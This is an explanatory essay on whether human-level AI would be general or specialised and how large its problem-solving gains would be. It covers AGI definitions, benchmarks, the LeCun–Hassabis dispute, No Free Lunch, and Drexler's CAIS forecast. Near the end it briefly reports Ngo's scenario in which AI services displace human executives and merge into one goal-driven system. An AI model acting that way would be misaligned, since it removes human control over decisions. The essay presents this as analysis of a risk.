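# Human-level artificial general intelligence: would it transform problem-solving, or will AI stay specialised?

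## What is being asked: general or specialised, large gains or small

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, planning, writing and learning new skills. One question is whether AI will come to reason across domains as people do or remain a set of systems that are each good at limited kinds of task. Another is whether general ability would bring very large gains in solving problems in fields such as medicine, engineering or mathematics. Answering one question does not answer the other, though people often treat them as the same.

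Existing AI systems already differ enormously in the range of tasks they can do. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. AlphaGo could do nothing else, not even play chess or explain its moves in words. GPT-6 Astra, a large language model that OpenAI released in September 2026, does several jobs that have little in common. OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the legal software firm Harvey uses the model to help lawyers draft complex documents. It also writes software and helps to prove theorems. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped to lower it to 186, according to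 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

### How training makes a system narrow or broad

AlphaGo and GPT-6 Astra are both built on neural networks, which are large collections of numbers that turn an input (a board position, a passage of text) into an output (a move, the next word). During training, a computer runs the network on many examples and keeps adjusting the numbers to improve the output. AlphaGo was trained only on Go, first on records of human games and then on games against itself.

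A language model's training also starts from one task, predicting the next word of a text, but that task is unusually demanding. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that predicting text well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. The finished model therefore has many uses. Developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and the training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely.

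A specialised system is AI built and trained for one task or one narrow family of tasks. A general-purpose model is one trained model that people use for many kinds of task. Some products don't fit neatly into either category. Astra for Law, for example, is a configuration of OpenAI's general-purpose model for the legal profession. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) reports that the product came first in an evaluation spanning 24 areas of law.

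Tools complicate matters further, because a language model can use other software for tasks it does poorly. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because people use it that way. They concede that this is odd, because the intelligence testers credit to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

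### Why definitions of AGI diverge

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technology. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article. Many others have since defined it in their own way. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues sort the best-known definitions by whether the system must already do the tasks or must be able to learn them, and by which tasks count.

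Suppose a model has no training in Estonian tax law but could master it in an hour from the statute book. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan describes AGI as AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human", so needing that hour of study would not disqualify the model. Under a definition based on present performance, the model fails at Estonian tax law until someone has taught it.

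Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, discuss the same choice by asking whether a young child, who learns fast but can do little, is as intelligent as an adult. They reason that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, while solving it eventually may need hardly any intelligence, because blind trial and error will succeed given enough time. That leaves speed of learning as the measure of intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues add the practical point that a tester can measure speed of learning, whereas defining intelligence by performance requires testing an ever-growing list of tasks.

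The widest definition of general intelligence counts every computable task. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their mathematical version, an agent's score is a weighted sum of the rewards it can expect in every environment that a computer could simulate. Each environment's weight is 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler environments count for more. The definition does not use human ability as a standard, and a machine could in principle score far above any person.

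A narrower definition of general intelligence covers anything people do, usually excluding physical work. This is the most common definition, but Goldfeder and colleagues object that human intelligence is itself specialised and so a poor model of generality.

A still narrower standard is work that people pay for. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI uses the term AGI for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Economic value is a possible yardstick, but Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, see two problems with it. Some aspects of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. And a system produces economic value only once people use it, which law or custom may prevent even when the system is capable.

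### Levels of AGI and "human-level"

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose a scale instead of a single threshold. They rate a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does at that standard). The examples in the table are theirs and date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
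|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, the chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

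A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. The language models of 2023 wrote short essays at the Competent level but were only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall. The tasks also include learning new skills.

The last column is now badly out of date on what models can do. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra probably marks the onset of AGI (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the models of that year were already AGI, because generality was the property that mattered. Morris and colleagues replied that being able to attempt mathematics doesn't count towards a model's generality until the model is reliably correct.

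Morris and colleagues do not fix the list of tasks for their scale, and they hesitate to say what share of them a system must pass, though they guess it will be very high and probably not 100 percent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality, where Morris and colleagues have only "narrow" and "general". This seems an improvement, since many systems do more than one thing but much less than everything. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that no agreed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks, so the laboratory that wrote the scale can revise it at its own discretion.

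"Human-level" also needs a careful definition. It means as good as people at the task in question, but the standard depends on which people. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so only people fluent in English set the standard for writing English. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. These standards can differ greatly. A weak Go program would beat most of a representative sample, because most adults have never learned the rules, but it would lose to nearly everyone who plays seriously.

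Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, rather than testing trades or games as such. They would plot a system's performance on each faculty against a human sample. A system could score above the median on all ten, or at the 99th percentile on nine and very poorly on the tenth. Calling either system simply "human-level" would leave out most of the test's findings.

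### Benchmarks, and tasks that resist them

Most measurements of AI come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, so that testers can compare systems. OSWorld 2.0, for example, is a set of computer tasks. In OpenAI's tests on a version of it, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, and the company's previous model scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

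A score like that is only as informative as the tasks used to produce it. Burnell and colleagues want test questions kept private, because a model trained on the answers may recall them. They also want each ability tested in several formats, because the format itself can raise or lower scores. In March 2026 they found that good benchmarks existed for problem solving and world knowledge, but that there were large gaps for learning, attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) and social cognition.

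Some tasks are much easier to score than others. A task is verifiable if a person or a program can check its answer reliably and with little effort. Examples include computer code with a good set of tests and proofs written in the language of Lean, a program that checks every logical step. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) presented new results on finding shortest routes through a network, with help from GPT-6 Astra and its successor on some of the proofs. The paper came with Lean files for the main results, which readers can run without having to trust the researchers or the models.

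Open-ended tasks, such as choosing a research question and much legal drafting, have no agreed automatic check, so their quality is a matter of judgement. For example, OpenAI's announcement quotes Harvey's head of applied research praising GPT-6 Astra for pointing out unsupported assumptions. This is the opinion of a skilled reader, who is also a customer, rather than a proof. Morris and colleagues suspect that open-ended tasks, though hard to benchmark, are better than traditional AI tests at reflecting what people value.

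The difference between verifiable and open-ended tasks matters in training as well as in testing. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A program can score millions of attempts at a verifiable task at little cost, but human judges, or a model that imitates them, have to score attempts at an open-ended one. A system could therefore have broad ability across subjects and still be better at one kind of task than the other.

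### Four possible outcomes

Breadth is the range of tasks a system does well or can quickly learn to do well. Gain is how much faster or more cheaply people solve problems because of AI, or how much further they get. AI can be general or specialised, and the gain can be large or small, which gives four possible outcomes.

If AI becomes general and the gains are large, the same kind of system will handle most intellectual work, from drafting contracts to designing experiments, and problems that would have taken generations to solve will take years. If it becomes general and the gains are modest, AI will be able to do almost any desk job, but new medicines and power stations will arrive at about today's pace.

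If AI stays specialised but brings large gains, a few single-purpose systems will each transform the field they were made for. If those gains are modest instead, AI will resemble today's grammar checkers, which people use daily but which have little effect on the pace of discovery.

People usually contrast general, transformative AI with specialised, limited AI. That leaves out general AI with modest gains and specialised AI with large ones. Definitions may be partly why. OpenAI's definition of AGI includes economic value, so anything that meets it will look important, and "general" starts to sound like "transformative". Similarly, Musser says people now use AGI to mean superhuman intelligence. He points out that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

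The two neglected combinations, general AI with small gains and specialised AI with large gains, are both coherent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that to change society at large, a technology must not only be general but also keep improving, spread throughout the economy and give rise to complementary inventions. A general system might fail to meet any one of these conditions, or might be too slow. Burnell and colleagues observe that a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours, though both have the ability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise distinguishes advances in AI capability from research and technological progress, which involves turning theoretical breakthroughs into widely available technologies. A program confined to one task can still bring a large gain if many other people's work depends on that task.

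Evidence about an AI system's breadth is therefore weak evidence about the size of the gains it brings, and the reverse is also true. High scores in law, programming and mathematics show that a model can handle many fields, but they are of little use in predicting when a new drug will reach patients. A single-purpose program that saves biologists years of laboratory work has brought a large gain, even if no machine ever learns to reason across fields.

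## The dispute over whether general intelligence exists

In December 2025, two of the best-known AI researchers argued in public over whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers the exchange.

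Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a February 2025 talk in which LeCun had already called "AGI" a misnomer for the same reason. Hassabis distinguishes universal intelligence from general intelligence. Universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter's formula measures, is the ability to act well in every computable environment. Hassabis uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He credits both the human brain and today's large AI models with this ability, because both are approximately Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Hassabis also conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it meets.

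In February 2026 LeCun, Goldfeder and two colleagues published a longer version of the case. They want the field to replace AGI as its goal with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI).

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

An AI has SAI if it can learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. The measure of SAI is how fast the AI learns.

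Despite its different name, SAI is close to some definitions of AGI. A system that met the definition of SAI would also count as AGI under Murray Shanahan's definition, which is also about learning. SAI is the stricter standard because the system has to end up better than people. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to that of the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. They differ from Chollet mainly in that they refuse to call such intelligence general and reject human ability as the benchmark.

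Speed of learning is also harder to measure than they suggest. Someone has to choose which new tasks to time, which raises some of the same problems as ever-growing lists of tasks. The definition covers only tasks with "utility", which the four authors do not define. And a model that has already read a lot of tax law will quickly learn one more country's rules, whether or not it is a good learner. Chollet's definition accounts for prior knowledge and experience, but the SAI measure, as stated, does not.

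### Chess and human blind spots

The case against AGI starts from the claim that even human intelligence is not general. Evolution fitted people for survival, so walking and seeing feel easy to them and chess feels hard, even though chess is easy to program and the other two are hard for machines. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is far weaker than the best programs. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, LeCun remarks that if people had general intelligence, nobody could buy a $30 gadget that beats them at chess.

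This example concerns how well people play chess, but generality is about how many different things they can learn. The brain that learns chess can also learn law, Norwegian and carpentry, and that range would be just as wide if machines beat people at all of them. Hassabis similarly replied that it was amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. Goldfeder and colleagues also mention echolocation, which is a better example for their side because it is an ability that other animals have and people lack.

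Their stronger argument comes from counting. Suppose a system receives ten yes-or-no facts and must answer yes or no. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible inputs. A rule can assign either answer to each input, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits. They argue that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems", and feel general because they can't perceive the rest. This is also their answer to Hassabis. They doubt that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, but even if it is, no real brain has unlimited time and memory.

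They are right that the appeal to Turing machines establishes very little. A laptop can also run any program, given enough time and memory, and nobody considers it intelligent for that reason. But the counting argument doesn't establish much either. Nearly all of the 2^1,024 rules are lists of answers with no pattern, which a learner could only memorise and nobody has any use for. According to Kahn's *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026), Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have, and those all lie inside the sliver.

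### Finite resources and negative transfer

Even if people are general enough, building machines that way might still be wasteful. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that, with a fixed amount of energy, a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them than one that spreads its effort over many. As the number of tasks approaches infinity, the energy available for each approaches zero. They find the same pattern in ecology, where a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one.

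This is clearly right for tasks that have nothing in common. If tasks share skills, however, the system can learn each skill once and reuse it, as when learning to read carefully helps with both contracts and medical notes. The point about infinity also applies only to the widest definitions of AGI, and perhaps not even to Legg and Hutter's. Their definition gives so little weight to more complex environments that an agent could ignore all but a finite number of environments and lose very little of its score, though that number might still be impractically large.

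Another difficulty is planning, which in the worst case takes an impossible amount of computation. A specialised agent can avoid some of this computation by restricting the situations it has to handle, but even a narrow task can require too much. LeCun's own example of an intractable problem, in the interview with Manyika, is finding the shortest route through a set of cities, which is about as narrow as a task can be.

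The argument from negative transfer has more evidence behind it. Negative transfer occurs when training on one task makes a system worse at another. A neural network uses the same numbers for all its tasks, so if training on two tasks pushes those numbers in opposing directions, progress on one undoes progress on the other. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) lists dissimilar tasks and very unequal amounts of data as further causes. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) describes how training a shared model for one language can make it worse at others.

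How much damage this does seems to depend on the training method. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model in mathematics, science, logic puzzles and programming. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns by imitating worked answers, and others used reinforcement learning. The researchers also varied whether the model studied the four subjects together or one after another.

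| Training method | Subjects together | One after another |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked answers | +7.4% | −23.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | +12.6% | +24.9% |

The figures are average changes from the model's starting accuracy. Most of the 23.1% fall came from logic, where accuracy dropped from 31% to 9%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method adjusted the network. Reinforcement learning's adjustments were over a hundred times smaller, and those for different subjects were nearly at right angles to one another, so they hardly interfered.

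The same four subjects in the same network interfered badly with one another under one training scheme but worked well together under three others. Negative transfer therefore looks more like an engineering problem than a law that rules out general systems, though one small model is weak evidence about the largest ones.

### Routing inside large models

Many large language models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, known as experts, and a router sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Goldfeder and colleagues take this as an admission by engineers that breadth comes from specialisation, and on their account a model that seems general is a collection of specialised networks.

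The experts are less specialised by subject than their name suggests. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded the routing in three open models on exam questions from 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains such as mathematics, the humanities, and business and law. For each pair of domains, they listed the experts that each domain used most, then divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was about 0.87 in every model, where 1 would mean identical lists. A small core of experts did most of the processing in every domain, handling sentence structure and the steps of reasoning, while experts outside the core supplied more of the subject knowledge.

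Experts do specialise, but often in something much narrower than a subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts that carry out precise operations whatever the text is about, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of the model Mixtral that found routing followed syntax more closely than topic. There is also some evidence of specialisation by subject. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that, in every layer examined, each domain made up a larger share of some experts' input than of the input overall.

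Even a perfect division by subject would not make the whole model narrow, just as a hospital can treat most illnesses although each of its doctors treats only a few. Goldfeder and colleagues partly allow for this. They expect an AI that folds both proteins and laundry to fall short of a protein specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization". With that exception, their argument becomes advice on how to build one broad system rather than a reason not to build it.

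### No Free Lunch

LeCun and his co-authors also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorems, a family of mathematical results that David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude from them that no single general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem, and LeCun told Manyika that for the same reason "there can never be a completely general intelligence".

A small example shows how the theorem about learning works. Three points, A, B and C, are each labelled yes or no, so there are eight possible labellings. A learner sees that A and B are both yes and has to guess C. Only two labellings fit, yes-yes-yes and yes-yes-no, and either guess is right for exactly one of them. The same is true whatever the labels of A and B are, so if all eight labellings are equally likely, every learner is right half the time, regardless of its method.

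The result depends on those equal chances. The table compares them with two other ways of distributing the probability.

| Labelling of A, B, C | Equal chances | Uniform labellings likelier | "Yes, yes" likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Yes, yes, no | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| No, no, no | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Each of the other five | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Chance that C is yes, once A and B are yes | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

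In the second case, a learner that expects C to match A and B is right three times out of four when those two agree. It has to guess at random when they disagree, so it is right two thirds of the time overall. A learner that expects C to differ from A and B when they agree is right only one third of the time overall. The last column shows that unequal chances are not enough by themselves, because in that column they don't make the seen labels informative about the unseen one.

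Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that the assumption of equal chances is strange. Under this assumption, a sky that had been blue for a thousand years would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. They prefer to give more weight to labellings that a short computer program can produce, much as Legg and Hutter do with environments. Some learners then beat chance, although the margin that Lattimore and Hutter can guarantee is very small.

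Researchers can test whether real problems are simple in this sense. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that if every possible dataset were equally likely, almost none could be compressed, whereas real data compress well. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, as images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks still learned to predict the labels, with mathematical guarantees on their error. Very different fields apparently share enough structure for one kind of learner to work in many of them.

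Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, objects that arguments of this kind just assume that some problems are likelier than others. They do, but the assumption is very hard to avoid. As Wolpert explains, even choosing the method that predicts held-out data best works no better than choosing the one that predicts it worst, unless one assumes something about which problems occur.

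Specialised systems need the assumption as much as general ones do. AlphaFold, Goldfeder and colleagues' model of successful specialisation, learns from known protein structures to predict unknown ones. If every possible pairing of proteins with structures were equally likely, it would do no better than guessing. So narrow systems have no inherent advantage under the theorem. The theorem does imply that a learner has to suit the problems it meets, which Hassabis conceded at the start, but it doesn't determine how wide a range of problems a single learner can suit.

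### The separate theorem about search

Goldfeder and colleagues cite *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) for No Free Lunch, but that paper is about search rather than learning. Wolpert and Macready consider an algorithm that looks for the lowest value of an unknown function by checking one point after another. They prove that, averaged over all possible functions, any two algorithms do equally well after the same number of checks. So, on average, an algorithm that always heads uphill finds low points as readily as one that heads downhill. In the learning theorem the data are given and the learner fills in the gaps, whereas a search algorithm chooses its own data as it goes.

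Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search algorithms tie over a set of equally likely functions if and only if shuffling a function's values among its points always produces another function in the set. Real landscapes, for example, fail this condition because a map with its heights shuffled at random no longer looks like any landscape. They consider the kinds of problem people face in practice unlikely to meet the condition.

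Wolpert and Macready agree that practical problems are not all equally likely. But they warn that the existence of structure does not by itself justify any particular algorithm, since someone has to know the structure and choose an algorithm that reflects it. This is probably the most useful point defenders of specialisation can take from the theorem, and it applies to broad classes of problem as well as narrow ones.

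### Do errors compound?

Goldfeder and colleagues also object to today's language models in particular. Because these models write a text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it, Goldfeder and colleagues say that errors grow exponentially with the length of the output. They cite a formula from a 2024 lecture by LeCun. If each step has a probability e of going wrong, the probability that all n steps are right is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1% and 1,000 steps, that is about 0.00004, or one in 23,000.

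The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only when errors are independent and never corrected. If the model instead corrects 99 of every 100 mistakes, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.01%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a lasting error rises to about 90%. Models can reread their work, run tests on their code and start again, and they have written long mathematical proofs that pass a formal checker. LeCun acknowledged to Manyika that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, though he considers this a primitive kind of search and no longer counts such systems as pure language models.

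Compounding errors have little to do with generality. The same formula would apply to a model that wrote only protein sequences, one piece at a time.

### The bitter lesson

In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton described a "bitter lesson": methods that use growing computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this lesson but do not think it counts against specialised systems, because a system can specialise through its training without its builders adding knowledge of the field by hand. As computing power grows, engineers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts their structures, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

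The distinction is sound, because a program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself would contain hardly any human knowledge of the game and could still do nothing except play Go.

It is much less certain that concentrating on one field will keep producing good results. Goldblum and colleagues write that neural networks replaced methods designed by hand for one kind of data, and that transformers then replaced separate kinds of network. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, now work for text, images and much else. LeCun says that the models that work well for proteins are specialised. But he also told Manyika that he hopes for a generic model, trained on data from many sources, which scientists could then specialise by training it further for an experiment that has produced only a little data.

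### What is left to disagree about

Much of the dispute is about words. In the interview with Manyika, LeCun calls it "a question of vocabulary" and says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that such machines would meet most people's definition of AGI, and that the reasonable version of LeCun's objection is purely terminological. Hassabis accepts that every finite system is specialised to some extent. Both men expect machines that match people in all domains, but neither expects one that can solve every possible problem.

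Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. Researchers who aim for human ability may neglect useful tasks that no person can do. This concern about priorities is reasonable, but it is not evidence that human-level generality cannot be achieved.

The two men do disagree about facts when it comes to language models. At Davos in January 2026, as Kahn reports, LeCun said these models would never reach humanlike intelligence because they can't predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. Hassabis also thought the models of the time were "nowhere near" AGI, but he believed one or two more breakthroughs might be enough, and put the chance of reaching it within the decade at 50%. At Google's I/O conference later that year, he said AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the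 foothills of the singularity"*.

The other factual question is whether, for the same money, a system built for one task does that task better than a broad system that also does many others. The answer may well vary by field. Predicting protein structures takes little knowledge of anything else, so a specialised system loses almost nothing by being trained only for that. A lawyer drafting a contract relies on general knowledge of language, business and how people behave, most of which a system trained only on contracts would lack.

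## Drexler's forecast that specialised services would add up to general intelligence

Many specialised systems could together cover as many tasks as one general system. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, made a detailed forecast of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected a growing collection of AI services, each with a bounded job, which he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Much writing on advanced AI at the time instead imagined a single agent, a system that pursues goals, which would improve itself until it surpassed people at everything. Drexler expected that the services together could do whatever such an agent could.

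Drexler also recommended this path because he thought it was safer. Nearly eight years later, one can check his prediction without deciding whether his advice was good.

### Services that build other services

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client. The client can be a person, such as someone who wants a letter translated, or another program. In a self-driving car, the software that recognises objects provides a service to the software that plans the route. Large services rely on smaller ones. For example, a system that answers spoken questions might use one component to recognise the words and another to interpret them.

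Drexler compares services to tiles covering a map, where each point is a possible task and similar tasks lie close together. The more versatile a service is, the larger its tile. When a request arrives, software locates it on the map and passes it to a nearby service.

Neural networks already do something similar with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Suppose the map has only two dimensions. A translation service is at (1, 0), an image-recognition service is at (0, 1), and a request to translate the text in a photograph might be at (0.8, 0.6). To compare two vectors of length 1, a program multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives 0.8 for translation and 0.6 for image recognition. Both services are close to the request, so a good system would use both. Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers. When Drexler wrote, the online retailer Alibaba already used this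 method to recommend products, with billions of items and customers.

Existing services won't cover every request, so one service has to develop new ones. For a task that resembles familiar ones, this could be an automatic procedure that picks a network design and trains it on examples. The first request would be slow and expensive, but later ones would be quick. For a less familiar task, AI systems that do AI research would look for new designs and training methods. Drexler takes general intelligence to be an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, so he counts the whole collection of services as general intelligence, even if no single service has that ability.

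Drexler's forecast depends heavily on the service that builds the others. That service has to find out what the client wants, choose a design and test the result, which seems to require broad understanding. Drexler argues that this job also divides into narrower ones, such as recommending a network design or selecting an algorithm. If it doesn't, producing the specialised services will take a general system, and CAIS becomes a forecast of AGI.

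### Learning and competence

Drexler thought people overlooked this possibility because they use "intelligence" both for learning quickly and for doing difficult things well. If a drug stopped an engineer from forming long-term memories, she could still produce brilliant designs. Learning and competence nearly always go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them. They train a network, then distribute copies that do the job without learning anything more.

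Machines can also pool their experience. If cars send their driving records to one training centre, the time needed to gather a given amount of experience is divided by the number of cars, so a thousand cars collect in an hour what one car would collect in about six weeks. The training cost per car falls by the same factor, and every car downloads the new skills, so a car that learned only from its own journeys could not compete.

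So the development process has to include the ability to learn new tasks, but the finished products don't need it. The collection of services as a whole would meet a definition of AGI based on learning, such as Murray Shanahan's, although no single product would.

Language models blur this distinction a little because they can learn temporarily while doing a task. A model whose weights no longer change can still read an Estonian tax statute and answer questions about it, though it loses that knowledge when the conversation ends.

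### Drexler's case against a single agent

Customers want particular tasks done, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and no single service needs every ability. Development services could supply new abilities as demand arose, so Drexler concluded that a general agent could do nothing that services couldn't. This conclusion is close to being true by definition. He notes that the "comprehensive" in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) is effectively equivalent to the "general" in AGI, so anything an agent could do already counts as something that services could do, and no evidence could count against that part of the forecast.

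Drexler's claims about training are easier to test. He called generality "a challenge, not a default" and saw no compelling advantage in training one system on radically different tasks, given that researchers had trouble transferring skills even between similar games. He thought it "implausible" that reinforcement learning on a single system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. People can learn organic chemistry and financial management separately because neither depends much on the other, and he expected the same to hold for machines.

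Drexler thought a specialised service could have broad knowledge. A translation system, for example, would benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, and could learn from a huge and varied collection of texts. Developers now train language models in a similar way. But Drexler expected the system to use that knowledge to translate better, whereas a language model trained this way can also write programs and summarise contracts.

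### Ngo and the chief executive

The AI researcher Richard Ngo responded within weeks, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system surpassed people at nearly everything. But he doubted that a collection of services could compete with such a system once it existed.

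One reason was that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and the impression changed as he wrote. He could not see how a service for understanding ideas would pass that impression to a service for writing essays. Another reason was that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it is probably more efficient to build those faculties once, in one system.

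In 2020 Ngo developed this into a contrast between two approaches to AI. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task it will perform. He compared this to electricity, a general technology that engineers still have to adapt to every appliance. In the generalisation-based approach, a system uses what it learned from other tasks to handle new ones with little or no training on them. His example was OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which learned only to predict the next word but achieved the best results of its time on many other language tasks. Ngo considers these approaches the ends of a spectrum, since the boundaries between tasks are partly arbitrary.

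Ngo's main example of work that needs generalisation is running a company. A chief executive sets the company's direction, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches. Each of these tasks depends on the industry, the company's size and culture, its competitors, its government, and how all of this will change over decades. To train a system directly for the job, developers would need either a realistic simulation of that setting or a very large number of real cases. Ngo thinks the simulation is virtually impossible. Real cases are scarce because there are few chief executives, and reinforcement learning often takes billions of steps. So the system would have to develop its skills on other tasks, where data are plentiful, and then apply them to running the company. Human executives do the same, since they neither evolved to run businesses nor practised it as children.

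Pooling experience works well for cars but is little help here, because there are far fewer chief executives than cars. Executives may also wait years to find out whether a decision was right.

Ngo seems to be right about where the skill has to come from, but that doesn't mean a single agent must do the whole job. One copy of a general model could analyse competitors while another drafted the speech, and a person could choose between the plans they produced. Ngo anticipated this arrangement in 2019 and predicted that it wouldn't last. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on the AI's advice, the company has no reason to employ one, and the separate services may merge into a single system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous.

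Ngo was confident that the task-based approach would still produce superhuman self-driving cars first, because driving generates so much data. He thought it might also automate most tasks in medicine, law and mathematics if developers could gather the right data. General models have since done better in law than this suggested, as Astra for Law shows.

### How foundation models changed the costs

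OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 forum post, argued that the report had missed the importance of foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular jobs. The post takes CAIS to suggest that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task, though it allows that Drexler may not have meant this. Training from scratch is reasonable when it takes little computation, but extremely wasteful when adequate performance requires around 10^25 arithmetic operations.

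The post illustrates the point with invented prices. Suppose automating any one task with its own system costs $1 trillion. Now suppose instead that a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion.

| Tasks automated | A separate system for each | One general model, adapted to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
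| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

The timing of automation would differ too. With separate systems, companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and the others slowly. With a general model, they could automate almost nothing until the model existed and almost everything soon afterwards. According to the post, the actual change should be less abrupt, because models have become more general gradually.

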